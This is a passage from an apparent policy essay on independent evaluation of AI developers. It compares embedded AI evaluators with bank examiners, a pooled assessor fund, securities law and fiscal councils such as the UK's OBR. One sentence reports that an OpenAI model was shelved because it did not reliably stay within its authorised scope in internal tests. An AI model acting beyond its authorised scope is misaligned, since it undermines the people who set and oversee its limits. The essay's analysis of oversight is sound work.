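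Bak-Coleman (2026) had made a broader complaint a few days earlier in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He traces links between AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Many donors and staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors had funded the groups that judged oil companies' safety. He also uses METR's own policy against it. Under that policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every potential conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

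None of this shows that any report was wrong. METR's most prominent finding of the autumn embarrassed Anthropic, which simple capture doesn't easily explain. The oil comparison is also imperfect, because many of these donors gave to AI safety out of fear of the technology, and that motive could push evaluators towards alarm as easily as towards leniency. But a reader who doesn't share the donors' views has some reason to discount the findings, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

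One partial remedy is a cooling-off period, a required wait before someone moves between an evaluator and a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its programme's protocols. Long waits would make a promised job less useful as a reward, but they would also shrink an already small field, because the people who best understand how a developer trains its models have often worked for one. Disclosure is much less burdensome, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and readers must judge for themselves how much it matters.

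### Resident bank examiners

Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators was the bank supervisor who works alongside the bank's staff. At the largest American banks, teams from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator, examine the bank year-round and have traditionally had desks on its premises. They read reports to management, meet the bank's risk staff, check samples of loans and follow up on earlier faults. Their daily work resembles what Anthropic has invited METR to do.

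Federal law entitles OCC examiners to examine all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, the OCC can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove the managers responsible. A bank's senior examiner who leaves the agency generally can't take a job at that bank for a year.

Banks pay for their own examination, since the OCC gets most of its budget from fees it charges them. But the OCC sets the fees, mainly according to the bank's size, and a bank that dislikes its examiners' conclusions still has to pay. Money from the examined company is therefore much less of a threat to the examiner's independence when the company can't choose the examiner or withhold the fee.

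Banks have sometimes regained a little of that choice by switching regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved its bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The thrift office also relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it had a reason to attract and keep them. Heavy losses led to Countrywide's sale in 2008, and Congress later abolished the thrift office.

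Legal powers also did not guarantee that examiners would use them. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the biggest banking groups, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its staff had not done more. In *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, Beim (2009) drew on interviews inside the New York Fed and found that supervisors had been too deferential to banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following them up. Employees were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and seeking consensus tended to weaken their conclusions. One employee reported seeing regulatory capture set in "within three weeks" of starting the job.

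Beim's report is good evidence that staff saw deference around them, but weaker evidence of how much harm that deference did. The interviews took place just after the financial crisis, when earlier deference was bound to look foolish, and the report didn't compare the regulator with a less deferential one. Many supervisors elsewhere, with different working habits, also missed the crisis.

Closeness also has benefits. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied what happened when a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised then paid out more cash and borrowed more, which raised their risk of failure relative to similar banks. Nearby supervisors seem to have restrained them, despite any friendships. The study covers supervisors in local offices, not examiners who work inside banks, so it can't show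 whether the largest banks' examiners are too close to the banks they supervise.

Examiners at the New York Fed could still defer to bankers because the law covered fees, selection and formal access but not daily working relationships. An examiner sees the same bankers every week and knows much less than they do about the bank's trades. She has the right to see any document but may not know which one to ask for, so a helpful contact is still valuable. Evaluators embedded at an AI developer face the same temptation to defer, and they also need the company's permission to be there. Rotating staff would limit friendships, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

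### A common fund

Anthropic's preference for "pooled or government" money resembles an earlier proposal by Koivula and Tlaie (2025). *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* suggests that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow as the companies invested more. Companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the audit fees of large American companies.

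An independent nonprofit would run the scheme, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for assessors, such as a record of finding faults in models and good internal security, and approve a list of methods that could change with the technology. Assessors who worked with a single developer would have to rotate after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

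This would copy two of Gujarat's changes, paying auditors centrally and having an outside party choose them. It would also give evaluators steadier money than philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie consider unpredictable and too small. Judging by METR's $71 million, donors can now support at least one substantial organisation. But donors tend to back groups they already know, whereas a fund could pay for less fashionable work or for a second team to check the first team's work.

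The money would still come from a handful of companies. If four of them contributed equally, each could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to set up the fund and provide the initial money, and industry would have a say in the requirements for assessors. A developer that could no longer pick its evaluator might therefore try to influence the people who now make that choice. Competitors who jointly decide what to buy and from whom also risk violating antitrust law, which is one reason to put an independent nonprofit in charge.

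Assessors would also depend on the fund. If it became the main source of work, a group that offended its managers might find no other customer. Satya Nadella of Microsoft raised a similar concern in September, when he welcomed embedded evaluation but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Several funds, or a fund alongside independent donors, would reduce this risk but require more administration.

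The harder objection is that a private fund cannot make a developer give access to the assessor the fund has chosen. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have enough access, and suggest encryption and secure test environments to protect trade secrets, but these measures would not compel a developer to cooperate. The fund's sanctions would be weak for the same reason. It could expel a company that retaliated against an assessor, but the company would then no longer have to pay the contribution or admit the assessor.

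## What happens after an unfavourable finding

An evaluator with steady funding, wide access and freedom to publish still can't order a developer to do anything. Under the reputation model, the developer has a commercial reason to act on a bad finding only if ignoring it would cost more than fixing the problem.

Fixing the problem can be expensive. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic told investors its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a long delay to the next model would probably soon hurt sales.

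### METR's threshold finding

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary set of safety rules, includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold in the version that took effect in July is met when two conditions hold. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI's research work is plausibly responsible, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

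The threshold is meant to trigger precautions. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans by then to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. She takes the protection against theft to mean security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* adds more intensive testing for weaknesses to these measures, none of which is a pause in training.

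In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's November review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's two judgements are consistent because a model can greatly speed up research without being very dangerous itself. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold.

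Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it was also describing its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two versions of its prospectus. In the first, filed on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its review on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

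Between those last two dates, on 9 November, Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In its safety documentation for Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this does not contradict the statement to investors, which concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go rather than a single model.

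Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who had defended the redactions, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat quotes him promising a company report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress, Anthropic's position under its policy, and new safety measures. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in the 10 November filing only that it was evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

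On 30 November, Amodei announced more concrete steps, which Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had delayed pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and had built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. These steps are close to what the threshold required, but only the promised report could show whether Anthropic thinks they are enough.

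It is hard to say how much of this METR caused. Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and he had been calling for slower development since September. Anthropic was also warning investors about the threshold before METR published its report. But METR's team had finished its work at Anthropic by then, and Anthropic had to read the report to redact it, so the company may already have known what it would say. METR's finding probably made the August position harder to defend. Anthropic's safety leadership largely agreed with the finding, though, so this case is a fairly easy test of the reputation model.

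METR's criticism also had an effect earlier in the year. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. The August report then understated the acceleration, and METR had to make a new complaint.

### Promises that a developer can rewrite

Anthropic wrote the threshold itself and can change it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among its policy changes. Revisions can be improvements, especially while researchers are still learning what to measure, but an evaluator can't hold a company to a standard that the company can relax after a bad result.

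In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead, and the world might be no safer.

That argument is serious, because one company's pause would not stop the others. But the new condition may rarely hold, since Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Even if an evaluator showed that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic could now keep training without breaking its word.

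thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus in a similar way: Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The six-week delay suggests that it will accept at least a small cost alone.

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) sets out a detailed scoring guide for these commitments and grades 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum each scored at least 60%.

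A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because a company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would also have scored badly. Wang and colleagues blame part of the uncertainty on vague wording and part on the White House agreement's lack of any mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. The 2026 accord adds an outside auditor, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so the public could remain just as uncertain.

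There is also evidence that developers will sometimes put safety ahead of commercial pressure and give up a product without a legal order. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

However, it is weak evidence about outside evaluators, because the reports credit OpenAI's own tests. A company can act on an internal result before anyone else knows about it and can choose how to describe the decision. Evaluators may have similar influence that outsiders never see, since a developer that expects a bad report has a reason to fix the fault before publication.

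### Who can make a finding costly

Customers can punish a developer by leaving if they hear about a finding, believe it affects them and have somewhere else to go. If half of customers met each condition, independently of the other two, only one in eight would leave.

The last condition seems to hold for many buyers. Hürriyet Daily News reports that at Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, openly downloadable models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. But these models attract buyers largely because they are cheap, so the shift isn't evidence that buyers care about safety findings.

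A few large customers could put more pressure on a developer than thousands of small ones. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two corporate clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If either made a satisfactory outside review a condition of its contract, Anthropic would have to take that seriously. But METR's threshold finding gives them little reason to do so, because it concerns a risk to everyone from Anthropic's internal research, and customers get a better product from the same research.

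*Employees* have more power because developers need scarce specialists, but enough of them have to agree and be willing to risk their jobs. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's staff then threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Employees can evidently force a reversal, but at OpenAI they used that power against the board members who were trying to hold the chief executive to account.

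Speaking up is also risky for employees, as the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals shows. Owning shares in the company can add to the risk. When Anthropic listed, its non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most existing shareholders had to keep the rest for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee who publicised a damaging finding during that time might reduce the value of shares she couldn't yet sell.

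*The press* mostly works by informing everyone else, so journalists have to notice the important finding and explain it well. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious fact in the document, but most coverage led with Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which had risen from "very low" to "low". Journalists can easily miss a finding deep in a long technical report, so an evaluator that can publish a short, plain summary has a better chance of being heard.

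*Legislators* have powers an evaluator lacks, such as the power to demand the unredacted evidence, but they have to care enough to act and have the votes. METR's assessment led to demands that Congress see the whole report, as Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* describes. thezvi credits the journalist Kelsey Piper with suggesting a subpoena. But the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and a call for a subpoena has little effect on a developer until a committee issues one.

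*Investors* will punish a developer if they expect a finding to reduce its profits. Anthropic's share sale is a rough test of this because it came so soon after METR's report. Anthropic offered shares at $70 to $78 on 10 November, the day it said it had met its threshold, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Eight days later it priced them at $83 and sold about 980 million, up from a planned 825 million. They opened at $111.50 the next day.

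The price might have been higher without the finding, but nothing suggests that investors were alarmed. Hürriyet Daily News attributes an earlier fall in the expected valuation, from about $2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, to slower revenue growth. METR confirmed that the company's products were improving about twice as fast as before. This is worrying for safety, but investors may even have welcomed the report, because faster improvement makes the business more attractive.

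Unhappy shareholders also cannot replace Anthropic's leaders. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can sell their shares, which lowers the price at which Anthropic can raise more money. That could matter later because the company has committed to roughly $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

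### When a safety claim becomes a statement to investors

Once a developer sells shares to the public, investors can also sue it over false statements. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* calls it the first of the leading model developers to list, so OpenAI had not listed by then. Google's parent company and Meta have been public for years, but AI safety claims are a smaller part of what their investors are buying.

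Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) registers the company's shares under the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 of that law lets buyers sue if a registration statement contains a false statement of material fact, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

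Statements elsewhere, such as in a blog post or a risk report, fall under a general rule against securities fraud. Investors have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The rule also protects people who buy shares privately, so it applies to OpenAI.

These laws may explain Anthropic's change of wording in November at least as well as METR's finding does. US courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as only a possibility when it had already happened. In 2021 an appeals court allowed such a suit over a security flaw that Google's parent company had left out of its warnings. Anthropic would have risked a similar suit if it had decided that it had met its threshold but still told buyers that it "may imminently" do so.

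"The risk is low" is harder to challenge because it is an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement is not unlawful just because it proves wrong. It can be unlawful if the company didn't believe it, or misled readers by leaving out facts about its basis. An evaluator that has seen both the company's private analysis and its public statement, as METR had for the August report, could provide the evidence needed for a legal claim on either ground.

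A company can be penalised for a misleading safety claim, but the penalty may come too late to prevent harm. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". A second crash, in March 2019, brought the number of deaths to 346. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later charged that Boeing had made the claim knowing of a safety problem in the flight-control software. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the charges.

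Securities law is also a poor substitute for a safety regulator because a developer can obey it by warning investors thoroughly and then carrying on. Anthropic's original filing had 93 pages of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), ranging from existential catastrophe to Amodei's personal reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also warned that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). After such warnings, investors would struggle to claim that they had not been told of the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and argues for a second prospectus to cover them.

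Vague promises also carry fairly little legal risk for a company. On the day of the listing, Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Courts often treat such general assurances as too vague for investors to rely on. A claim that a particular filter ran on every conversation would be much easier to test in court, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep such claims out of public documents.

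Under Section 11, investors can recover nothing while the shares are worth more than the offering price, so Anthropic's shares would also have to fall below $83. People hurt by a model who own no shares have to rely on other laws. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that these companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Published findings could help show what the developers knew.

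In US securities cases, investors generally cannot obtain a company's internal documents until a judge decides that their complaint is detailed enough to proceed. An evaluator's report could supply the necessary details, unless the developer has redacted them.

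## Fiscal councils: a legal right to information without power to compel

Investors and evaluators can struggle to see a developer's internal documents. In many countries, a fiscal council can get internal government documents by asking, because the law gives it a right to official information. But very few councils can make a government change its budget, so once a council has reported, it relies on its reputation, much as METR does.

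*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) counts 39 councils at the end of 2016. The oldest, in the Netherlands, dates from 1945, but two-thirds began work after 2007, when the financial crisis had left many governments deep in debt.

### Why governments forecast too hopefully

An optimistic growth forecast lets a government spend more today without appearing to break its borrowing limits. Suppose a government collects 40% of national income in tax and overestimates growth by one percentage point a year. After five years, the economy is about 5% smaller than planned, and tax revenue falls short by about 2% of national income. If the government has already committed the money, it has to borrow the difference.

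Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof, in *The Political Economy of Fiscal Transparency and Independent Fiscal Councils*, distinguish two reasons politicians borrow too much. Politicians who may lose the next election care less about debts that somebody else will have to manage. Politicians also borrow to look competent, because voters notice low taxes and good services more easily than how a government paid for them.

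A council can weaken the second motive by helping voters see whether a government is managing well or just borrowing. Beetsma and Debrun's *Fiscal Councils* uses a formal model to show how this can reduce excessive borrowing even if the council has no direct control over policy. The model depends on voters hearing the council's message and caring about it.

Most countries have not given councils a veto because taxing and spending involve choices about who gains and who loses, and voters expect to be able to remove the people who make those choices. A veto would also give great weight to forecasts that are often wrong. The UK's council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), therefore does not comment on whether a tax or spending measure is desirable, or tell the government what targets to adopt. Belgium and the Netherlands are partial exceptions, because their governments must use a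 council's forecasts when preparing the budget, though ministers still decide what to do about them.

### A British forecast, step by step

The OBR began work in 2010, and Parliament set out its powers in the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*. The OBR must produce at least two forecasts a year and has "complete discretion" over how it does so. It must take the government's stated policies as given, even if it doubts ministers will stick to them.

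Section 9 of the Act gives the OBR a right of access "at any reasonable time" to all government information that it reasonably needs for its work. The OBR can also require anyone who holds the information to explain it. The right covers only what ministers and government departments hold, and any other law that restricts disclosure overrides it. The section sets no penalty for refusal.

The OBR's March 2024 forecast shows how this works in practice. The OBR later investigated the forecast and published the details in its *Review of the March 2024 forecast for departmental expenditure limits* (2024).

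The departments own most of the computer models for tax and welfare. The OBR gives them its assumptions about the economy, such as how fast earnings will grow, and the departments calculate what these imply for income tax or benefits. Officials then present the results at meetings called challenge panels, where OBR staff ask how well the model has matched recent data and can request changes. The process goes through several rounds. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, also sends the OBR estimates of what new policies will cost, and the OBR questions them until it decides whether to certify them.

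The OBR had much less detail about the budgets of individual departments, which cover about 40% of public spending. The Treasury supplied overall totals, and the OBR estimated how far actual spending would differ from them. At a challenge panel on 8 February 2024, the Treasury advised the OBR to keep assuming that departments would underspend their day-to-day budgets by £2.9 billion in the coming financial year. It pointed out that expected inflation had fallen and that a one-off payment of £1,500 to most civil servants would not recur. The OBR agreed and forecast spending of £430.2 billion.

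The OBR had some reason to be relaxed about this part of the forecast. In the nine years before the pandemic, its year-ahead forecasts of this spending had been wrong by an average of only £1.2 billion, or 0.3%.

On 6 March 2024, the OBR published its forecast alongside the government's Budget. The law requires it to publish its reports, lay them before Parliament and explain the main assumptions and risks. The Treasury has no right to approve the text. The OBR also publishes logs of its substantive contact with ministers and their advisers, which show when the two sides met or exchanged drafts. It did so with its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2024).

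Jeremy Hunt, then the Chancellor in charge of the Treasury, used the forecast to show that he could cut a payroll tax and still meet his target for reducing debt. The OBR judged that he would meet it with £8.9 billion to spare, a small margin for a government that spends about £1.2 trillion a year. The OBR judges whether the government is on course to meet the target that ministers choose. The government has adopted the OBR's forecasts as its official forecasts. It may disagree with them, but it has committed to explaining why to Parliament, which is a mild form of "comply or explain".

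### The missing £9.5 billion

After Labour won the general election in July 2024, the new government soon published an audit of the spending plans it had inherited. The audit estimated that departments needed £21.9 billion more than the forecast allowed. The OBR opened its review the same day and asked the Treasury how much of this extra spending it had known about in the spring.

In its reply, the Treasury gave the figures as they stood at the February meeting. Departments faced £23.8 billion of extra costs, including £5.8 billion for asylum and illegal migration. A central reserve could cover £12.7 billion of that, and the Treasury expected another £4.6 billion to disappear during the year. This left spending £6.5 billion above the official plans. The OBR had forecast spending £2.9 billion below those plans, so the gap between its forecast and the Treasury's figures was £9.5 billion after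 rounding.

The Treasury had not shown the OBR this analysis. After the February meeting, the costs grew, and the Treasury took £3.5 billion from the reserve to fund the health service and local authorities. It didn't tell the OBR about that either.

In its defence, the Treasury said its advice had assumed the government would later change its policies to bring spending back within the plans. But the government had not identified or announced any such changes at the time of the Budget.

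The OBR concluded that, with the full information, it would have forecast materially higher spending, though it could not say how much higher. Its chair, Richard Hughes, told Sky News that nothing in the review was "a legitimisation" of the new government's £22 billion figure, according to The Independent. Part of that total had arisen after March, and some of it depended on the new ministers' own decisions.

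The OBR had a right to see the £9.5 billion estimate but didn't know there was anything unusual to ask for. Under a memorandum between the OBR and the Treasury, Treasury officials were already supposed to warn the OBR if a forecast seemed to be going wrong, but the memorandum was not legislation and they did not follow it. In DeAngelo's terms, the OBR failed to find the problem, so its freedom to report did not help.

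The information came out because an election gave the files to politicians who had strong reasons to publish them. AI developers have no close equivalent. A new chief executive might disclose a predecessor's mistakes, but she would usually have the same shareholders and the same reasons to protect the company's reputation.

The changes that followed obliged the Treasury to volunteer information instead of waiting for questions. Reeves (2024), the new Chancellor, promised in a letter to Hughes to amend the charter that governs the OBR's work. The Treasury would have to give the OBR an assessment of the pressures on departmental budgets for the current and following year, and the OBR could question it. The OBR's own review recommended, among other things, that:

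- a member of the Treasury's board sign off the information on departmental spending;
- the Treasury report every quarter on the reserve and the claims against it;
- the OBR meet departments' finance directors itself;
- the OBR be free to forecast that departments will overspend, as well as underspend;
- the OBR be able to publish the information it receives under the new arrangements.

These measures carry no penalty for hiding a problem, but they make accidental omissions less likely and deliberate concealment more embarrassing. The signature identifies a responsible senior official, and the meetings give the OBR a second source to compare with the Treasury's account. An evaluator at an AI company could ask for the same measures without a law requiring them.

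### Access and appointments elsewhere

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), founded in 1974, works for Congress, but the executive branch holds much of the information it needs. Federal law lets the CBO's director obtain data directly from government agencies, which must provide any available material the director considers necessary unless disclosing it would break the law. As written, this right is slightly stronger than the OBR's, which covers only what the office "reasonably" requires. The CBO can't issue subpoenas or fine an agency that refuses, but it works for congressional committees that can issue subpoenas.

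Congress can ignore the CBO's findings. In 2025, Senate Republicans measured the cost of extending expiring tax cuts against a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue, so the extension appeared to cost nothing. The CBO still published its conventional estimate, which for the final law was about $3.4 trillion of extra borrowing over ten years. Legislators had the information before they voted and passed the law anyway.

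European Union countries rely more on *comply or explain*, under which a government must either follow a council's assessment or say publicly why it won't. Beetsma and colleagues describe a draft directive of December 2017 that would have written this into EU law, but governments did not agree on a revised version until April 2024. Under the revised version, a government that rejects certain assessments by its national council, such as those on whether it is obeying its own fiscal rules, must publicly explain why within two months.

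A government can satisfy this duty with a poor explanation, but it can no longer stay silent. If the council turns out to be right, opponents and journalists can quote the government's dated statement. Several countries had such duties before the revision. Beetsma and colleagues found that experience with them was mixed and their influence unclear, and the new rules are too recent to have much of a record.

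The OECD's *Recommendation on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) is the usual reference for designing fiscal councils, and sets out 22 principles under nine headings. The OECD wants legislation to guarantee councils timely access to all relevant information and to spell out any exceptions. It says a council's budget should match its tasks, and suggests that multi-year funding commitments would make it more independent. It also says governments should choose a council's leaders for their technical ability and give them fixed terms that don't follow the electoral cycle, and that the law should specify when they can be dismissed.

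The OECD (2025) applied these ideas when it commented on a bill for a Northern Ireland council. It objected that the bill set no professional qualifications for members, and noted that many countries require a second authority, such as a parliamentary budget committee, to approve each appointment.

In the UK, the Chancellor appoints the three members of the committee that runs the OBR, but each appointment needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Members can serve at most two terms of up to five years each, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury launches recruitment campaign for Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility*. An AI developer, by comparison, can replace its evaluator without anyone's consent.

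These principles are not binding, and governments don't always follow them. Twelve years after the OECD adopted them, its *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) still lists access to information and stable, adequate resources as the key challenges for councils.

### Do councils improve forecasts?

Beetsma and colleagues, in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examined whether councils make a difference, using data on 27 EU countries, which have published comparable forecasts since 1999. They subtracted the estimate made a year after the event from each forecast made a year before it. A positive result means the government was too optimistic.

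On simple averages, countries with a council overestimated their primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) by less than countries without one. The difference was about 0.7% of national income for the primary balance, but much smaller for economic growth, at just over 0.1 percentage points.

But countries with councils may differ from others in other ways. The researchers compared each country with itself over time and removed the effects of shocks that hit every country in the same year. They also controlled for the strength of each country's fiscal rules, its debt and the state of its economy. The table gives their baseline results. The first three rows concern forecasts, and the last concerns what governments actually did.

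| Outcome | Estimated effect of having a council | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about growth | 0.34 percentage points lower | Could easily be chance |
| Optimism about the primary balance | 0.74% of national income lower | Could be chance |
| Size of the error in the primary balance, in either direction | 1.13% of national income smaller | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Compliance with budget-balance and spending rules | 1.06% of national income better | Significant only at the 10% level |

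These effects would be large if real. The reduction in the size of budget errors is about two-thirds of the average error. The improvement in compliance is slightly larger than the average amount by which countries missed their budget-balance rules, which was 0.94% of national income. But the 10% level is a weak standard, because each of the last two results would have had up to a one-in-ten chance of appearing even if councils had no effect.

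Beetsma and colleagues suggest why councils might improve budget forecasts more than growth forecasts. Banks, research institutes and international bodies all forecast growth, so it is easy to notice when a government's forecast differs too much from theirs. The government has closer to a monopoly on information about its own finances, so a council with inside access can add more there. By the same reasoning, access to an AI developer should be most useful for checking claims about internal models and incidents.

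Fiscal councils seem to improve compliance with budget rules largely by making forecasts more accurate. When the researchers accounted for the error in each budget forecast, the separate effect of having a council was no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that a realistic forecast makes it harder to plan a budget that will break the rules.

Prudent governments may be more likely to create councils, and they would probably have forecast carefully anyway. Comparing each country with itself over time accounts for this if its prudence is constant, but not if a government turns careful after a crisis and then creates a council as one of several reforms. To separate the effect of the council from that of the new caution, the researchers looked for something that made countries create councils but did not otherwise affect their forecasts, and couldn't find it.

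EU law partly answers this, since it pushed reluctant governments to set up councils too. But the same crisis brought closer European supervision and more nervous lenders, which might have improved forecasts without any council. The sample was too small to show whether councils that countries chose to create worked better than those created under outside pressure.

The researchers also couldn't tell which features of a council matter. When they measured councils' legal independence and budget protection instead of just whether a country had a council, no feature stood out. Their results therefore give some support to councils as a whole but can't show that a legal right to information is better than access by agreement.

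Other studies are similarly suggestive. Beetsma and colleagues cite earlier research that links councils to healthier budgets, though healthier budgets might have led to the councils. The OECD also cites IMF work from 2017 that associates councils with lower borrowing costs. In contrast, *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2012) found that international organisations, which governments don't control, forecast budgets no more accurately than governments do, and that political distortions affected their forecasts too. One likely reason is that these organisations have to get much of their information from the government, so its bias can affect their forecasts.

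### Budgets without a council

In September 2022, the UK government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had offered to prepare one, but the new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, did not accept. This was legal because ministers had called the package a "Growth Plan" instead of a Budget, and the OBR could still produce its two yearly forecasts at other times.

The announcement came on a Friday, and the following Monday the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from under 4% to about 5% within days. On the Wednesday, the Bank of England promised to buy bonds to calm the market. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement, and his successor reversed most of the tax cuts. The prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned soon afterwards.

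The missing forecast was only one reason for the panic. Investors could see that the tax cuts were large and that the government had not said how it would pay for them. Interest rates were rising around the world, and British pension funds had made investments that forced them to sell bonds as prices fell, which drove prices down further. Still, everyone knew that the OBR could have produced a forecast and that the Chancellor had chosen to do without it, so, like Milgrom's buyer, they could draw their own conclusions from its absence. A developer that silently exits a review avoids this reaction.

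Parliament later closed the gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. As the OBR explains, the Act requires an independent assessment of any fiscally significant measures, with some exceptions. The threshold is about 1% of national income, and the exceptions cover temporary responses to emergencies. If ministers don't ask for an assessment, the OBR can produce one anyway. The government can still go ahead with measures that the OBR thinks it can't afford.

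Hungary's government went much further. Its Fiscal Council started work in 2009 under George Kopits, a former IMF economist, with its own professional staff. Viktor Orbán's new government took office in 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament, and the council criticised its budget. Parliament responded by removing the money for the council's staff. A new council replaced the old one, consisting of the heads of the central bank and the state audit office and a chair chosen by the country's president.

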